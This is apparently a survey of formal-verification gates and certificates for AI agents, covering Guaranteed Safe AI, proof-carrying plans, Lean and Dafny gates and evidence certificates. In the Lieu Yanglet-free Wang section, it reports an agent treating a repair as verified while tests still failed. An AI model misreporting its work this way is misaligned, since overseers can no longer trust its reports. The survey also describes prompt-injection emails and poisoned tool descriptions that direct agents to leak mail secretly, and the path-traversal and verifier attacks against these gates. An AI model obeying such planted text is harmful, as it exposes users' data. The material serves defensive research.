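A world model can be approximate as long as it includes everything that can happen. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, and it may also include things that cannot happen. Suppose the payment tool charges a varying fee of at most 3 euros. The model can represent the fee as a range from 0 to 3, and the verifier must then show that the balance stays at or above zero for every fee in that range. With a balance of 100 euros, this allows payments of up to 97. It blocks a payment of 98 even when the fee is only 1 and the balance would cover both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, with a set of possible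 behaviours for each person, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them.

Possible errors in the model limit the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000.

The applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose vary greatly in difficulty. For a program that translates code from C to Rust, the specification requires the new program to behave the same as the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model covers only the inputs and what an attacker can do, whereas a medical diagnosis system would need a model of the human body.

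### Can anyone verify the model of the world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that "mathematical proofs work on symbol systems not on the world". His example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to establish that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave roughly 80 per cent of the risk.

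Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict whether a new virus is harmful would be to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A simulation would also need detailed starting data, and Google's researchers took years to map one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

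Dickson's last objection would apply even if someone had a perfect model. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot make anything dangerous. The buyer can check the proof, but must also find out whether the machine in the laboratory matches the proof's description, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. That takes a physical inspection, which the user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot carry out.

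In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the gate would check that the requested sequence was on the list. This makes the proof easy, since the gate only compares strings of letters. But it also makes the board's judgement part of the trusted computing base, and the aim is more modest than in the 2023 paper, where design programs would release only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

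In the discussion below Dickson's post, Omohundro added that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that known physics covers everyday conditions. Another commenter, who favoured proof-carrying code, replied with a distinction that I find more useful than the dispute about physics.

 

Proofs are much better suited to establishing what a program does than to establishing all the consequences that may follow. For example, a programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests would require a model of that server that included the bug.

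Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defended sound over-approximation and recommended monitoring the system as it runs. If observations stopped matching the world model, a simpler backup system would take over. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had criticised the programme in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called it "vaporware" and doubted that anyone could build an over-approximation that was both sound and useful. For example, a model that allows the payment fee to be anything up to the whole balance is sound but blocks every payment. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction to a message would probably block every message.

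Hatfield-Dodds also thought that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The proponents have the better case, because the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, which monitoring tests. An alarm may still come too late if the action is irreversible.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must allow accurate models. But a safety proof has to cover every harmful outcome, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way. Dalrymple and colleagues also pointed out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

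The largest research programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, has since moved towards software. ARIA, the British government's research agency, funds the programme, and Dalrymple led it at the time of the change. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled a planned phase of specialised machine-learning research. Its work on tools had concentrated on controlling physical systems, and was widened to include verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He attributed the change to rapid progress in general AI models, which he expected to acquire the necessary skills anyway, and did not mention the critics. Physical applications remain a longer-term aim, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still lists balancing energy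 grids and designing clinical trials.

### Meijer's design: the whole program first

An agent that works with email and files is easier to check, because its tools are programs with a limited set of effects. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Erik Meijer, a programming-language designer who had worked at Microsoft and Meta, described a way to check such an agent's plans.

His example is an agent with one tool that fetches mail and another that sends it. A user, Michelle, asks it to summarize her emails. In one of them, an attacker claims that company rules require an external backup of the mailbox, and instructs the agent to send a summary to an outside address without telling her. An ordinary agent may obey, and Michelle then receives a normal-looking summary that doesn't mention the leak.

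In Meijer's design, the model must write a complete program before any tool runs. At that point it has seen Michelle's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of her emails. Leaving out the formatting, the program is:

```
emails  := fetch_mail()
summary := summarize_emails(emails)
return summary
```

The names "emails" and "summary" are placeholders for values that do not exist yet. When the program runs, the attacker's message becomes part of the value of "emails", but the message cannot add a step because the list of steps is already fixed. The summarising tool is itself a language model, so the message could still distort the summary, but that tool cannot send email.

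The attacker might instead tamper with the description of a tool, which the model does read beforehand. Meijer gives the example of a description of the mail-fetching tool that demands, "for compliance reasons", that a summary also go to an outside address. The model might then add a step before the last line:

```
send_email(to: outside address, body: summary)
```

A verifier checks the program against a safety policy before the program runs. The policy forbids any flow of data from fetched mail (the source) to the body of a message sent outside the company (the sink). The verifier marks "emails" as private, then marks "summary" as private because the program computes it from "emails". It finds "summary" in the body of a message to an outside address and rejects the whole program before any of it has run, so no actions need to be undone.

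The policy has to use exactly the same tool names as the program. In Meijer's article, the first program calls the tool fetch_mail, but the policy refers to fetch_email. A verifier that compared the names literally would not recognise fetch_mail as the source and would let a leak through.

His second example is about getting the specification right. A user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The deletion tool accepts patterns, and the model writes a program whose only step is to delete "*.txt", meaning every text file. If the postcondition is only that foo.txt and bar.txt no longer exist, this program satisfies it even if it also deletes notes.txt.

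Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. He adds to the tool's description the condition that files not matching the pattern stay unchanged. The user's task also needs a condition that every file except foo.txt and bar.txt remains. Without it, deleting "*.txt" would still pass, because the tool would be behaving as described. With both conditions, the verifier rejects "*.txt" and can accept a program that deletes the two files one at a time, because the first step changes only foo.txt and the second changes only bar.txt.

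Meijer describes a design in which the agent must supply proofs, but in his email example the consumer does all the checking. He suggests checking data flow with ordinary program-analysis tools such as CodeQL, and checking conditions like those on the files with automatic provers. This approach resembles the Linux kernel's verifier more than proof-carrying code. He also acknowledged that nobody had formally measured how planning everything in advance affects the quality of an agent's answers.

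### Plans that come with proofs

In a talk the following year, Meijer brought the design closer to proof-carrying code (AI Engineer, *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act*, 2026). The coding agent Claude Code had wiped one of his files while he was preparing his slides. He argued that nobody can prove an answer in ordinary language is safe, because "safe" has no mathematical definition for such text, but that an agent's effects on files and accounts are easier to define. He therefore proposed that the model deliver a plan with a proof that the plan obeys the policy, and that a separate component check the proof and carry out the plan.

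The plan must be in a form that the proof can refer to. Lean has a type for computations that act on the outside world, but Meijer described a value of this type as a black box that one can run but not inspect. He therefore represents the plan as a data structure that lists each operation and what follows it.

The write-up of the talk includes a small Lean example. A plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or remove a file and continue. The policy, NoDeletion, has two rules:

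- a plan that finishes immediately satisfies NoDeletion;
- a plan that reads a file satisfies NoDeletion if the rest of the plan does so for every possible content of the file.

No rule covers removing a file, so a plan that removes one cannot have a proof. For a plan that reads a file and reports its length, the proof applies the second rule, takes an arbitrary text as the file's content, and then applies the first rule. Because the text is arbitrary, the proof holds even if an attacker has hidden instructions in the file. The component that runs plans accepts only a plan paired with such a proof.

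Meijer credited the idea to the academics who developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s, and referred his audience to an implementation by Nada Amin of Harvard and others. The proof covers only the operations in the plan, so it would not help if the component that reads files also deleted them. The command that destroyed Meijer's file had blanked it without removing it, so if plans could also write to files, the NoDeletion policy would need a rule against overwriting.

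### Repairing a data pipeline on a branch

In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) instead let the agent experiment freely on a copy of the data. They work at Bauplan, which makes a data lakehouse, a cloud system for storing and analysing a company's tables. Much of the work in a lakehouse is done by pipelines, programs that turn raw tables into cleaned and combined ones. Their example pipeline builds table A from New York taxi trips and a list of zones, then builds table B from A.

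Bauplan handles tables the way the version-control system Git handles code. Each pipeline run happens on a branch, which starts with the same data as the main version but keeps its changes separate. If the run succeeds, the system merges the branch into the main version in a single step. If it fails after writing table A but before writing table B, the system merges nothing, so nobody reads a new A alongside an old B.

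For the experiment, Tagliabue and Greco broke the pipeline by recreating a known conflict between two Python packages, in which NumPy 2.0 had caused crashes in programs that used pandas 2.0. The agent could read the error logs, query the tables, create branches, change the code (including the required package versions), and rerun the pipeline. The agent had no internet access from inside the pipeline and no direct access to the stored files.

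When the agent reported a repair, a function called the verifier checked the agent's branch, which could be merged only if the function returned true. Tagliabue and Greco compare the verifier to the proof checker in Necula and Lee's work, with the data's owner as consumer and the agent as producer. But the agent supplies no proof, and the verifier is an executable test that the owner writes. Tagliabue and Greco say this test is less about formal properties than about what the business expects of its tables.

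A test of this kind checks one result. If it checks that B has rows and that no fare is missing, a repair that silently dropped half the trips would pass. So would a repair that worked on today's data but failed on tomorrow's. A proof about the repaired code could cover every input. However, the test needs no model of the pipeline, because it checks the actual tables.

The paper describes a feasibility demonstration and gives no success rates. Tagliabue and Greco report that models differed greatly in how often they succeeded, how much text they generated and how many tool calls they made. Some, such as GPT-5-mini, failed, but their failures did not disrupt the production data. This is evidence that the branches isolate the agent's work, but it is little evidence of how well the verifier works. The verifier's hardest task is to catch a repair that looks right but is wrong.

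In a follow-up paper, *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026) gave the verifier a smaller role, as a first check before an engineer supervises the merge. Later, in *GitLake*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a preliminary formal model of the branching and merging on which the isolation depends. In *Skill Issues*, Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues (2026) tested lakehouse agents on hundreds of tasks with automatic checks, and raised their scores on unseen tasks by 31.9 per cent by improving their instructions. These scores don't measure how many bad repairs the checks would miss.

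### Plans, branches and irreversible steps

Meijer's verifier checks a plan before any of it runs, so it can protect against irreversible actions, such as sending an email. It needs an accurate description of every tool, and it works best when the model can plan the whole task in advance. Tagliabue and Greco's verifier checks a result that already exists on a branch. This lets the agent read error messages and retry, but only where the system can keep the agent's changes separate. Even a merge is not always fully reversible, because someone may have made a decision based on the new data before the owner restores the old tables.

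A plan can allow for some uncertainty. If an agent has to pay an invoice that it has not yet read, the program can use a placeholder for the amount and include a test:

```
amount := read_total(invoice)
if amount ≤ 30 then pay(supplier, amount)
```

If the starting balance is 100, this cannot cause an overdraft, whatever the invoice contains. A fraudulent invoice could change the amount within that limit, but not the recipient.

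Now suppose the agent must ask the supplier for a discount, read the reply, and decide whether to pay, bargain further or cancel the order. The right choice depends on what the reply means, and a program written in advance can't anticipate every reply. It would have to hand the decision to a language model with access to the payment tool, which would bring back the risk of prompt injection. A branch doesn't help either, because the agent can't withdraw an email that the supplier has read.

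The agent could write a new plan after each reply and have it checked. But plans that are safe individually may together overdraw the account, like the two withdrawals of 60 euros, so the verifier would have to keep a record of what the agent had already done. In 2026, several groups built gates that check each action as the agent proposes it, and some also keep such a record.

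## April to June 2026: checking an action, a sequence or the agent framework

Papers from the spring of 2026 place the check on a single action, a sequence of actions, or the framework that runs the agent. A single payment is easy to check because the amount, recipient and balance are already available. But checking one action at a time can miss the combined effect of several, and the check offers no protection if the surrounding software lets actions bypass it.

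### A trade as a conjecture

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, a gate for financial firms. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10 per cent of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, then translates the rule into Lean, a step called autoformalization. If Lean rejects the translation, Aristotle revises it until it compiles.

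Later, a trading agent might ask to buy 50,000 Apple shares at the market price. A program called the orchestrator intercepts the request, adds facts such as the capital available, and turns the result into a conjecture, an unproved statement. If Lean can prove that the trade satisfies the rules, the gate releases the trade. Otherwise, it blocks the trade and logs the error.

Suppose the firm has 100 million dollars available, so the limit is 10 million. At 180 dollars a share, the trade costs 9 million and the conjecture is true, but at 210 dollars it costs 10.5 million and no proof exists. However, an order at the market price executes at whatever price sellers are asking when it arrives. If the price rises from 199 to 201 dollars after the check, the firm spends 10.05 million and exceeds the limit, even though the proof was valid for a cost of 9.95 million.

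The agent in this design doesn't supply a proof, so the gate has to find one. Because a kernel can only check proofs, Rashie uses a Lean tactic called grind to search for them. Nobody can prove anything about a particular trade before the agent proposes it, although the paper attributes the protocol's speed to doing the heavy proving in advance, while the firm sets up its policy. This hardly matters when a rule only compares two numbers, because the search is trivial. The gate could just as well compute the answer, as a policy engine (a program that decides from fixed rules whether to allow an action) does. With more complicated rules, the search might fail for a trade that the rules permit. Rashie labels every failure "refuted", which is too strong, but blocking the trade is still the safe response.

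The paper's figure of about 5 microseconds per check comes from Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules. Amazon's engineers modelled Cedar in Lean, proved theorems about the model, and tested its answers against those of a version written in Rust. The Lean model took 5 microseconds on average to answer a request, and the Rust version took 7. The paper's figure is therefore the time taken to run the model, and it doesn't include any time for finding or checking a proof.

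Rashie reports no measurements of the protocol itself. The plan is to start in a "shadow mode", in which the gate checks trades after they happen and the firm compares the results with human reviewers' decisions. Until someone does this, nothing supports the paper's prediction that firms will be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". Rashie identifies the translation step as the main vulnerability, since an attacker who gets Aristotle to mistranslate a restricted action as a permitted one will obtain a valid proof. The fallback is to run everything in a sandbox, which can keep rogue code away from the firm's other computers but cannot stop a bad trade that the gate has approved.

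### Deleting nine files

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, describes a certificate that also covers an action's effect, which a rule about a trade's size does not. The certificate records the action, its arguments, and the state before and after. It also contains proofs that the earlier state meets the action's precondition, that executing the action on that state gives the later one, and that the later state meets the postcondition.

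In Koomullil's example, a user asks an agent to delete drafts more than 30 days old and merge the remaining notes into one document. The state is a table of each file's date, content and owner. The precondition for a deletion is that the file exists, is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and is in a permitted folder. The postcondition is that the new state equals the old one minus that file.

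In Koomullil's hypothetical example, the agent proposes nine deletions. The gate blocks two and the other seven run. The gate allows the deletion of notes/old_meeting.md, which is 52 days old and belongs to the user. It blocks the deletion of notes/shared/team_design.md because that file belongs to the team, so the precondition fails.

The gate can prove the precondition before the tool deletes a file, but it can complete the rest of the certificate only after the deletion, when there is a later state to describe. If the tool also deletes a neighbouring file, the postcondition fails and the log shows the fault, but too late to prevent the damage. For an irreversible action, prevention therefore depends on the precondition and on the tool behaving as described. A designer could prove in advance that, according to the tool's description, every permitted deletion removes one file and nothing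 else. Hill and colleagues' proofs about the robot hand worked this way. The check after the deletion would then test whether the real tool had behaved as described. That test also depends on an accurate reading of the disk, because the Lean proof is about the recorded states.

To cover a sequence, Koomullil requires the state before each action to equal the state after the previous one. Otherwise, an agent with 100 euros could justify two withdrawals of 60 euros from the same opening balance. On a shared disk, another program may change a file between two steps and violate this requirement even though nothing is wrong. Koomullil sketches an extension that would let each step declare which outside changes it tolerates, but has not built it.

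As defined, the certificate for a sequence is invalid if any step is unsafe. The seven deletions can go ahead only because a further rule keeps the largest part of the plan that meets all the conditions. That is reasonable here because the deletions don't depend on one another, but it would be risky if a later step assumed that an earlier one had happened. The merge comes close to this, because its precondition is only that every input file exists, which doesn't establish whether the two files the agent failed to delete belong in the merged document.

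### What an audit of axioms can find

A producer could try to cheat by submitting an unfinished proof. Lean lets users mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and it then accepts the theorem with a warning. Lean also has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes any "sorry". Koomullil accepts a certificate only if this list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and any assumptions the certificate openly declares. Koomullil audited 46 definitions and theorems this way. None contained a "sorry", and 17, including all those about agents' actions, depended on no axioms.

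That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the main theorem about actions requires little proof. The theorem is that every step in a certified sequence is safe, and each certificate already contains the proof for its own step. The assumptions are in the definitions instead, such as the choice of "owner = user" as a condition for deletion. Koomullil likewise says that the audit cannot show that "the property is the right one".

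### Eighteen unsafe actions

Koomullil tested the precondition check on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5 and nine file tools. Koomullil originally planned to hide malicious instructions in the material the agent read, but GPT-5 refused more than 95 per cent of them. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs, including reading a password file, deleting other people's files, and making six deletions when the limit was five.

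| Gate | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 |
| List of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 |
| Conditions checked in Lean | 12 of 18 |

The Lean gate did not block any of the six legitimate deletions and similar changes in the test, but it fell well short of Koomullil's target of a 95 per cent block rate. It enforced its conditions in every case, but missed six actions that the test counted as unsafe. Five were deletions that the policy allowed because they were within its limit of five, and the gate stopped the next one. The sixth was an attempt to move a recently changed file, which the gate missed because its conditions for moving a file did not mention the file's age.

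The comparison with the pattern list somewhat favors the Lean gate, because many of the attacks concerned facts that only the Lean gate could look up, such as a file's owner. A conventional policy engine with access to the same facts might have blocked the same 12 attacks. Koomullil bypassed the model to insert the attacks, so the experiment tests the gate but doesn't measure how often an agent would propose such actions.

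GPT-5 proposed only an action and its arguments, while the gate evaluated the conditions and issued the certificate. According to Koomullil, rechecking a certificate takes less than 100 milliseconds. That is fast enough for deleting files, but it could be up to 20,000 times as long as the figure Rashie took from Cedar.

### Six permitted queries

Inspecting a single deletion cannot enforce a limit of five deletions, because the limit applies to a sequence. In *No Certificate, No Execution*, Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) therefore require a certificate for the whole sequence, which they call a trace. Before execution, a trace records the steps the agent intends to take and the evidence, approvals and computations that support them.

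They prove by counterexample that checking steps one by one is not enough. Suppose a logged-in user may query a table of identity records, but the privacy policy limits each user to five queries within a certain period. If the agent makes six queries in that period, each query passes its own check, but the sequence as a whole breaks the policy.

The rule on share trades has the same weakness. If "available capital" means whatever is left, an agent can spend 10 per cent of it, then 10 per cent of the remainder, and so on. After ten trades it has spent 65 per cent of the opening capital without exceeding the limit.

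A gate can enforce the query budget only if it keeps a record of earlier queries. Liu Yanglet and colleagues call this record proof memory, and point out that a certifier can enforce only the distinctions its memory preserves. Here the record must distinguish four earlier queries from five, because a fifth query is allowed and a sixth is not. A simple counter is enough if the period is a calendar day. If the limit applies to any 24-hour period, the gate must also store the times of the last five queries. The gate counts queries per user, so an agent with two accounts could make six queries, three from each, and stay within the policy as written.

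### Four axioms and two short theorems

Liu Yanglet and colleagues then set out when certificates make execution safe. They assume four axioms:

- The policy determines a set of permitted traces.
- The certifier is sound, meaning that it certifies only traces in that set.
- The executor runs a trace only if the certifier has certified it.
- What the executor actually does conforms to the certified trace, and this conformity keeps it within the policy. If the two diverge, the executor must stop, undo its work or call for review before it does anything irreversible.

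The first theorem is that every trace submitted for execution is permitted. The executor runs only traces that have certificates, and by soundness, every trace with a certificate is permitted. The second theorem uses the conformity axiom to extend this result to what actually happens. Each proof takes a few lines because the axioms already contain almost all of the conclusion.

The hard part is building a certifier that satisfies the soundness axiom. Necula and Lee had to prove soundness, instruction by instruction, for a particular processor and policy. Liu Yanglet and colleagues assume it for policies that may cover evidence, privacy and financial risk. Their conformity axiom is also demanding. If a payment tool adds an unexpected fee of 3 euros to an approved payment of 98 euros, the executor must detect it before the money leaves the account.

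A certifier that rejects every trace is sound but useless, so the paper also defines a measure of how much a certifier lets through. The share of proposed traces that are certified equals 1 minus the share the policy forbids, minus the share that is permitted but not certified, plus the share that is forbidden but certified. Suppose an agent proposes 100 traces and the policy forbids 20. If the certifier rejects 15 of the 80 permitted traces and wrongly accepts 2 of the forbidden ones, it certifies 80 − 15 + 2 = 67, and about 3 per cent of the traces that run are forbidden. Applying the formula to a real agent would require an independent way to tell which traces the policy permits. The paper reports no experiments.

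Planning the whole trace in advance is also difficult because the supplier's reply is unpredictable. Liu Yanglet and colleagues let the certifier approve a long task in stages, checking again before each irreversible action. The certifier may also refer a case to a person, and a certificate may include human approvals.

### A framework proved safe for any model

All these designs assume that the gate's own code works. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to prove this for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of steps. After each step, the framework follows the arrow that matches the action the step returned to reach the next step.

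They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover, and represented the language model as a method with no body that returns an action. Because the method has no body, Dafny has to prove that the safety policy holds for every action the method could return. The proof therefore holds even if the model is careless, hostile or more capable than any that exists today, and regardless of what an attacker wrote in an email.

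The proof compares an abstract description of the system, which specifies which events are safe, with a detailed one that follows the framework's loop. Moon and Varshney's method requires proofs that the two start in matching states and that each step of the detailed description corresponds to a step of the abstract one. By induction, the detailed description never allows anything that the abstract one rules out. When the model issues a forbidden request, both descriptions record a step with no effect.

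For PocketFlow, the proof establishes three invariants: every file path the agent has read starts with the path of its workspace folder, every tool it has called is on an approved list, and the number of steps never exceeds a maximum. No new proof is needed when the agent runs, because the framework performs tests that the proof has shown to be sufficient.

The exact wording of these invariants matters. The Dafny version of the rule on files is StartsWith(path, workspace root). If this is an ordinary comparison of text and the workspace is /work, the path /work/../etc/passwd satisfies the rule, even though ".." means "go up one folder" and the path leads to the system's password file. Some other part of the system would have to simplify the path before the check. Similarly, the protection from the rule on tools depends on which tools are on the list. If one of them runs arbitrary commands,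 the agent can do almost anything with a valid proof, and Moon and Varshney warn against exposing such tools.

They also have to assume complete mediation, which they call effect exclusivity. If a step in the graph contains ordinary Python code that opens a network connection, the proof doesn't cover it. The user must trust Dafny, its translation into Python, the Python system, and a small piece of code that turns the model's text into an action.

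Language models wrote most of the formal material. Moon and Varshney ran their automated pipeline four times, on one agent that reads files and another that retrieves documents. Dafny verified each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and each pipeline run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Moon and Varshney also fed the compiled framework both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones. They do not report a trial in which a live model tried to get past the limits.

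One of the pipeline's successes did not enforce the intended rule. The document agent was supposed to read only approved documents, but the template for its safety policy had fields only for file paths and tool calls. In one version, the language model left the list of tool calls permanently empty. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could read. The proof passed Dafny and three additional tests that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch weak specifications. In the other version, the model that wrote the safety property had no access to the agent's code. It treated reading a document as a tool call, which preserved the rule as a restriction on tool calls.

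### Checking that the steps fit together

Moon and Varshney's proof assumes the model might do anything. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume nearly the opposite, that the model does every step properly, to find out whether a workflow could then succeed. A workflow here is a written plan for what an agent should do at each step, which information it should use and what it should pass on.

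Lean first checks the structure, for instance that every variable a step reads has already been produced. A language model then reads each step's instruction and writes a precondition and postcondition for that step. Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. In one faulty workflow, a step collected evidence as a list of "snippets", each with a text and a source. The step that wrote the answer expected "passages" with quotations and page numbers, along with a summary. Lean reported the mismatch before the agent ran.

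To carry facts from one step to the next, Wang and colleagues add an axiom to Lean that if a step's precondition holds, its postcondition holds in some later state. The axiom does not guarantee that the model will reach that state. It is also too strong, because the published definition lets a step have any postcondition, including "false". If such a step's precondition holds, the axiom implies that "false" holds in some state, and from this contradiction Lean can prove anything. The flaw need not affect their experiments, in which the axiom only links ordinary steps, but a consumer could not safely accept the axiom in proofs from a stranger.

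Unlike the other groups, Wang and colleagues tested whether formal checking improves an agent's work. Using five language models, they compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed on each of two benchmarks. On 50 hard programming problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of real software faults, agents solved 58.3 per cent with workflows that passed and 43.5 per cent with those that failed. On 100 questions about AI papers, the scores were 36.6 and 27.5 per cent.

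With so few workflows, the ones that passed could have been better for unrelated reasons. Repairs provide stronger evidence. In one failed programming workflow, later steps had no access to what earlier ones had found. Giving them access raised GPT-5.2's score from 52 to 62 per cent and that of another model, GLM-5, from 48 to 60. The conditions seem fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues examined 1,460 by hand and found 36 errors, none of which changed whether a workflow passed.

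Even so, agents using the approved workflows failed on about four in ten of the programming problems. Either the model didn't do what a step required, or the workflow's conditions weren't enough to ensure a correct repair. In one case, GPT-5.2 reached a step called verify_fix and treated its repair as verified while tests were still failing. Wang and colleagues found this by checking the record of the run afterwards, partly with another language model as judge. The check that approved the workflows is useful for designing them, but it cannot serve as a gate because it assumes the model follows each step, which a gate would have to enforce.

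### Who supplies the proof?

| Work | What it checks | Who produces the proof | What the user must trust besides the prover | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashie | one tool call | the gate, for each call | the translated policy and the data about the firm | none |
| Koomullil | one action, or a chain of them | the gate, for each action | the conditions and the record of the state | GPT-5 agent, with 18 unsafe actions inserted |
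| Liu Yanglet and colleagues | a planned sequence | left open; a separate certifier must approve it | the policy, the certifier and the match between plan and execution | none |
| Moon and Varshney | the framework's code | language models and Dafny, in advance | the policy, the Python system and the absence of other routes out | compiled framework, fed with test actions |
| Wang and colleagues | the design of a workflow | Lean, in advance, from conditions a language model wrote | the conditions and the model's performance of each step | five models on programming and reading tasks |

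None of the tested systems has the acting agent supply a proof for the gate to check, unlike Necula and Lee's system, where the code producer supplied one. Such a proof would save the gate very little work for the conditions in these examples. A gate that can look up a file's owner needs only one comparison to decide whether the user may delete the file. A proof from the agent becomes valuable when a condition is hard to prove but the proof is easy to check. For example, before the agent runs a program it has written, the gate may need to verify that the program will access files only inside one folder, whatever input it receives.

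## 2025 to 2026: certificates about what the agent saw and who authorised it

Suppose an agent has a valid proof that it may pay 30 euros if the invoice is genuine and the balance is 100 euros. The proof does not show that the invoice is genuine. The agent concluded this from an email, so a fraudster who writes a convincing email can get the payment even though the proof is valid.

Axioms alone cannot prove that an invoice is genuine, so a person or program has to check and report the result to the gate. Since 2025 several groups have designed certificates that carry such reports, for example a signed statement that a particular server returned a particular page. Unlike a proof, which anyone can recheck from its text alone, a signed report is only as reliable as its issuer. In Appel and Felten's logic, the report is "A says F", and the gate can conclude F from it only by assuming that A has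 authority over F.

### Evidence that the model cannot write

An agent that works from screenshots, documents and web pages may click a button because its model misidentifies the button as belonging to the company's bank. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) point out in *Hallucination as Exploit* that the agent then treats a precondition for the click as met when it isn't. An attacker can therefore succeed with a misleading page that contains no hidden instructions, and a filter that searches for such instructions won't detect the attack.

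The evidence-carrying agents design starts with a list of the facts, called predicates, that each kind of action depends on. Each list is called a schema. Before an agent sends an email, for instance, the recipient must be trusted, the body must match what the user wanted, and the attachment must be one the agent may send. Five schemas cover clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending, and extracting data.

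The model proposes an action, and separate programs called verifiers gather the evidence for it. One verifier reads the page's underlying code, another recognises text in the image, and a third reads the browser's description of the page for screen readers. Each certificate records the type of fact, its value, the region of the screen, the source, the verifier, a confidence score, the time and a trust label. In one example from the paper, a text-recognition certificate has the value "Pay Vendor A", a confidence of 0.93 and a label for untrusted visual content. The certificate is evidence that the words appear on the screen, but not that the company owes Vendor A anything. The label prevents the gate from treating the words as the user's instruction.

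The gate allows an action only if every predicate in the schema has a certificate with enough confidence and the required level of trust. The model's own text never counts as a certificate. If evidence is missing but the action is reversible, the gate refers the action to the user. If the evidence contradicts the action, or a required source is missing, the gate blocks it.

For the 30-euro invoice, text recognition could certify the amount and the account number on the page. Confirmation that the account belongs to the supplier has to come from another source, such as a list the company maintains itself. Zhang and colleagues rely on three such sources: the user's instruction, the browser's record of where a page came from, and lists of approved addresses that web pages cannot change.

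### Adding up the errors

Verifiers make mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues bound the probability that a false claim by the model turns a refusal into permission:

P(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

Here δ_schema is the probability that the schema omits a predicate that matters, and δ_impl is the probability that a bug lets the action bypass the gate. For each unsupported predicate p in the schema, ε_p is the probability that the gate still receives an acceptable certificate for it, and the sum covers all such predicates. An action can be wrongly allowed only if at least one of these errors occurs, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their probabilities.

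Suppose a fraudulent payment has two false predicates: that the account belongs to the supplier, and that the user asked for the payment. Using invented numbers, let the schema error be 1 per cent, the implementation error 0.1 per cent, and the two verifier errors 2 and 3 per cent. The bound is their sum, 6.1 per cent, so a fraudster who makes 100 such attempts can expect at most about six to succeed.

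The sum gives a higher bound than necessary, because the gate requires a certificate for every predicate. Both verifier errors must therefore occur together, which cannot happen more often than the rarer of them. That lowers the bound to 3.1 per cent. If the two errors are independent, they coincide 0.06 per cent of the time and the bound falls to 1.16 per cent, most of which is the risk of an incomplete schema.

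Independence is a strong assumption, because whoever controls a web page controls its code, its appearance and its description for screen readers. When Zhang and colleagues attacked two unprotected verifiers together, all 100 attempts succeeded.

They also tried to measure the schema error. Experts listed 50 predicates that 12 new tools would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 46 per cent of them on a strict count and 44 of the 50 on a lenient one. Testing the schemas against attacks raised the lenient count to 48, and an expert added the last two, which took under a minute per tool. The share of missing predicates understates the risk, since one omission can leave a whole tool unprotected. Two missing predicates are only 4 per cent of the 50, but they could affect two of the 12 tools, or 17 per cent.

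### What the zeros are worth

Zhang and colleagues report no unsafe actions in any of their main tests of the finished system. The table lists four of these tests.

| Test | Unsafe attempts | Allowed | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 constructed tasks, complete system | 140 | 0 | 2.67% |
| 120 tasks in a live browser | 85 | 0 | 4.3% |
| Direct attacks on the verifiers, after hardening | 1,700 | 0 | 0.22% |
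| Replay of 7,488 recorded tasks, certificates assumed correct | 4,805 | 0 | 0.08% |

The upper bounds are needed because a short run of successes can be luck. A system that allowed 2 per cent of unsafe actions would still have about a 6 per cent chance of stopping all 140 in the first test. The test with the lowest bound in the table is the least informative about real use, because it assumes that every certificate is right and so checks only the gate's logic.

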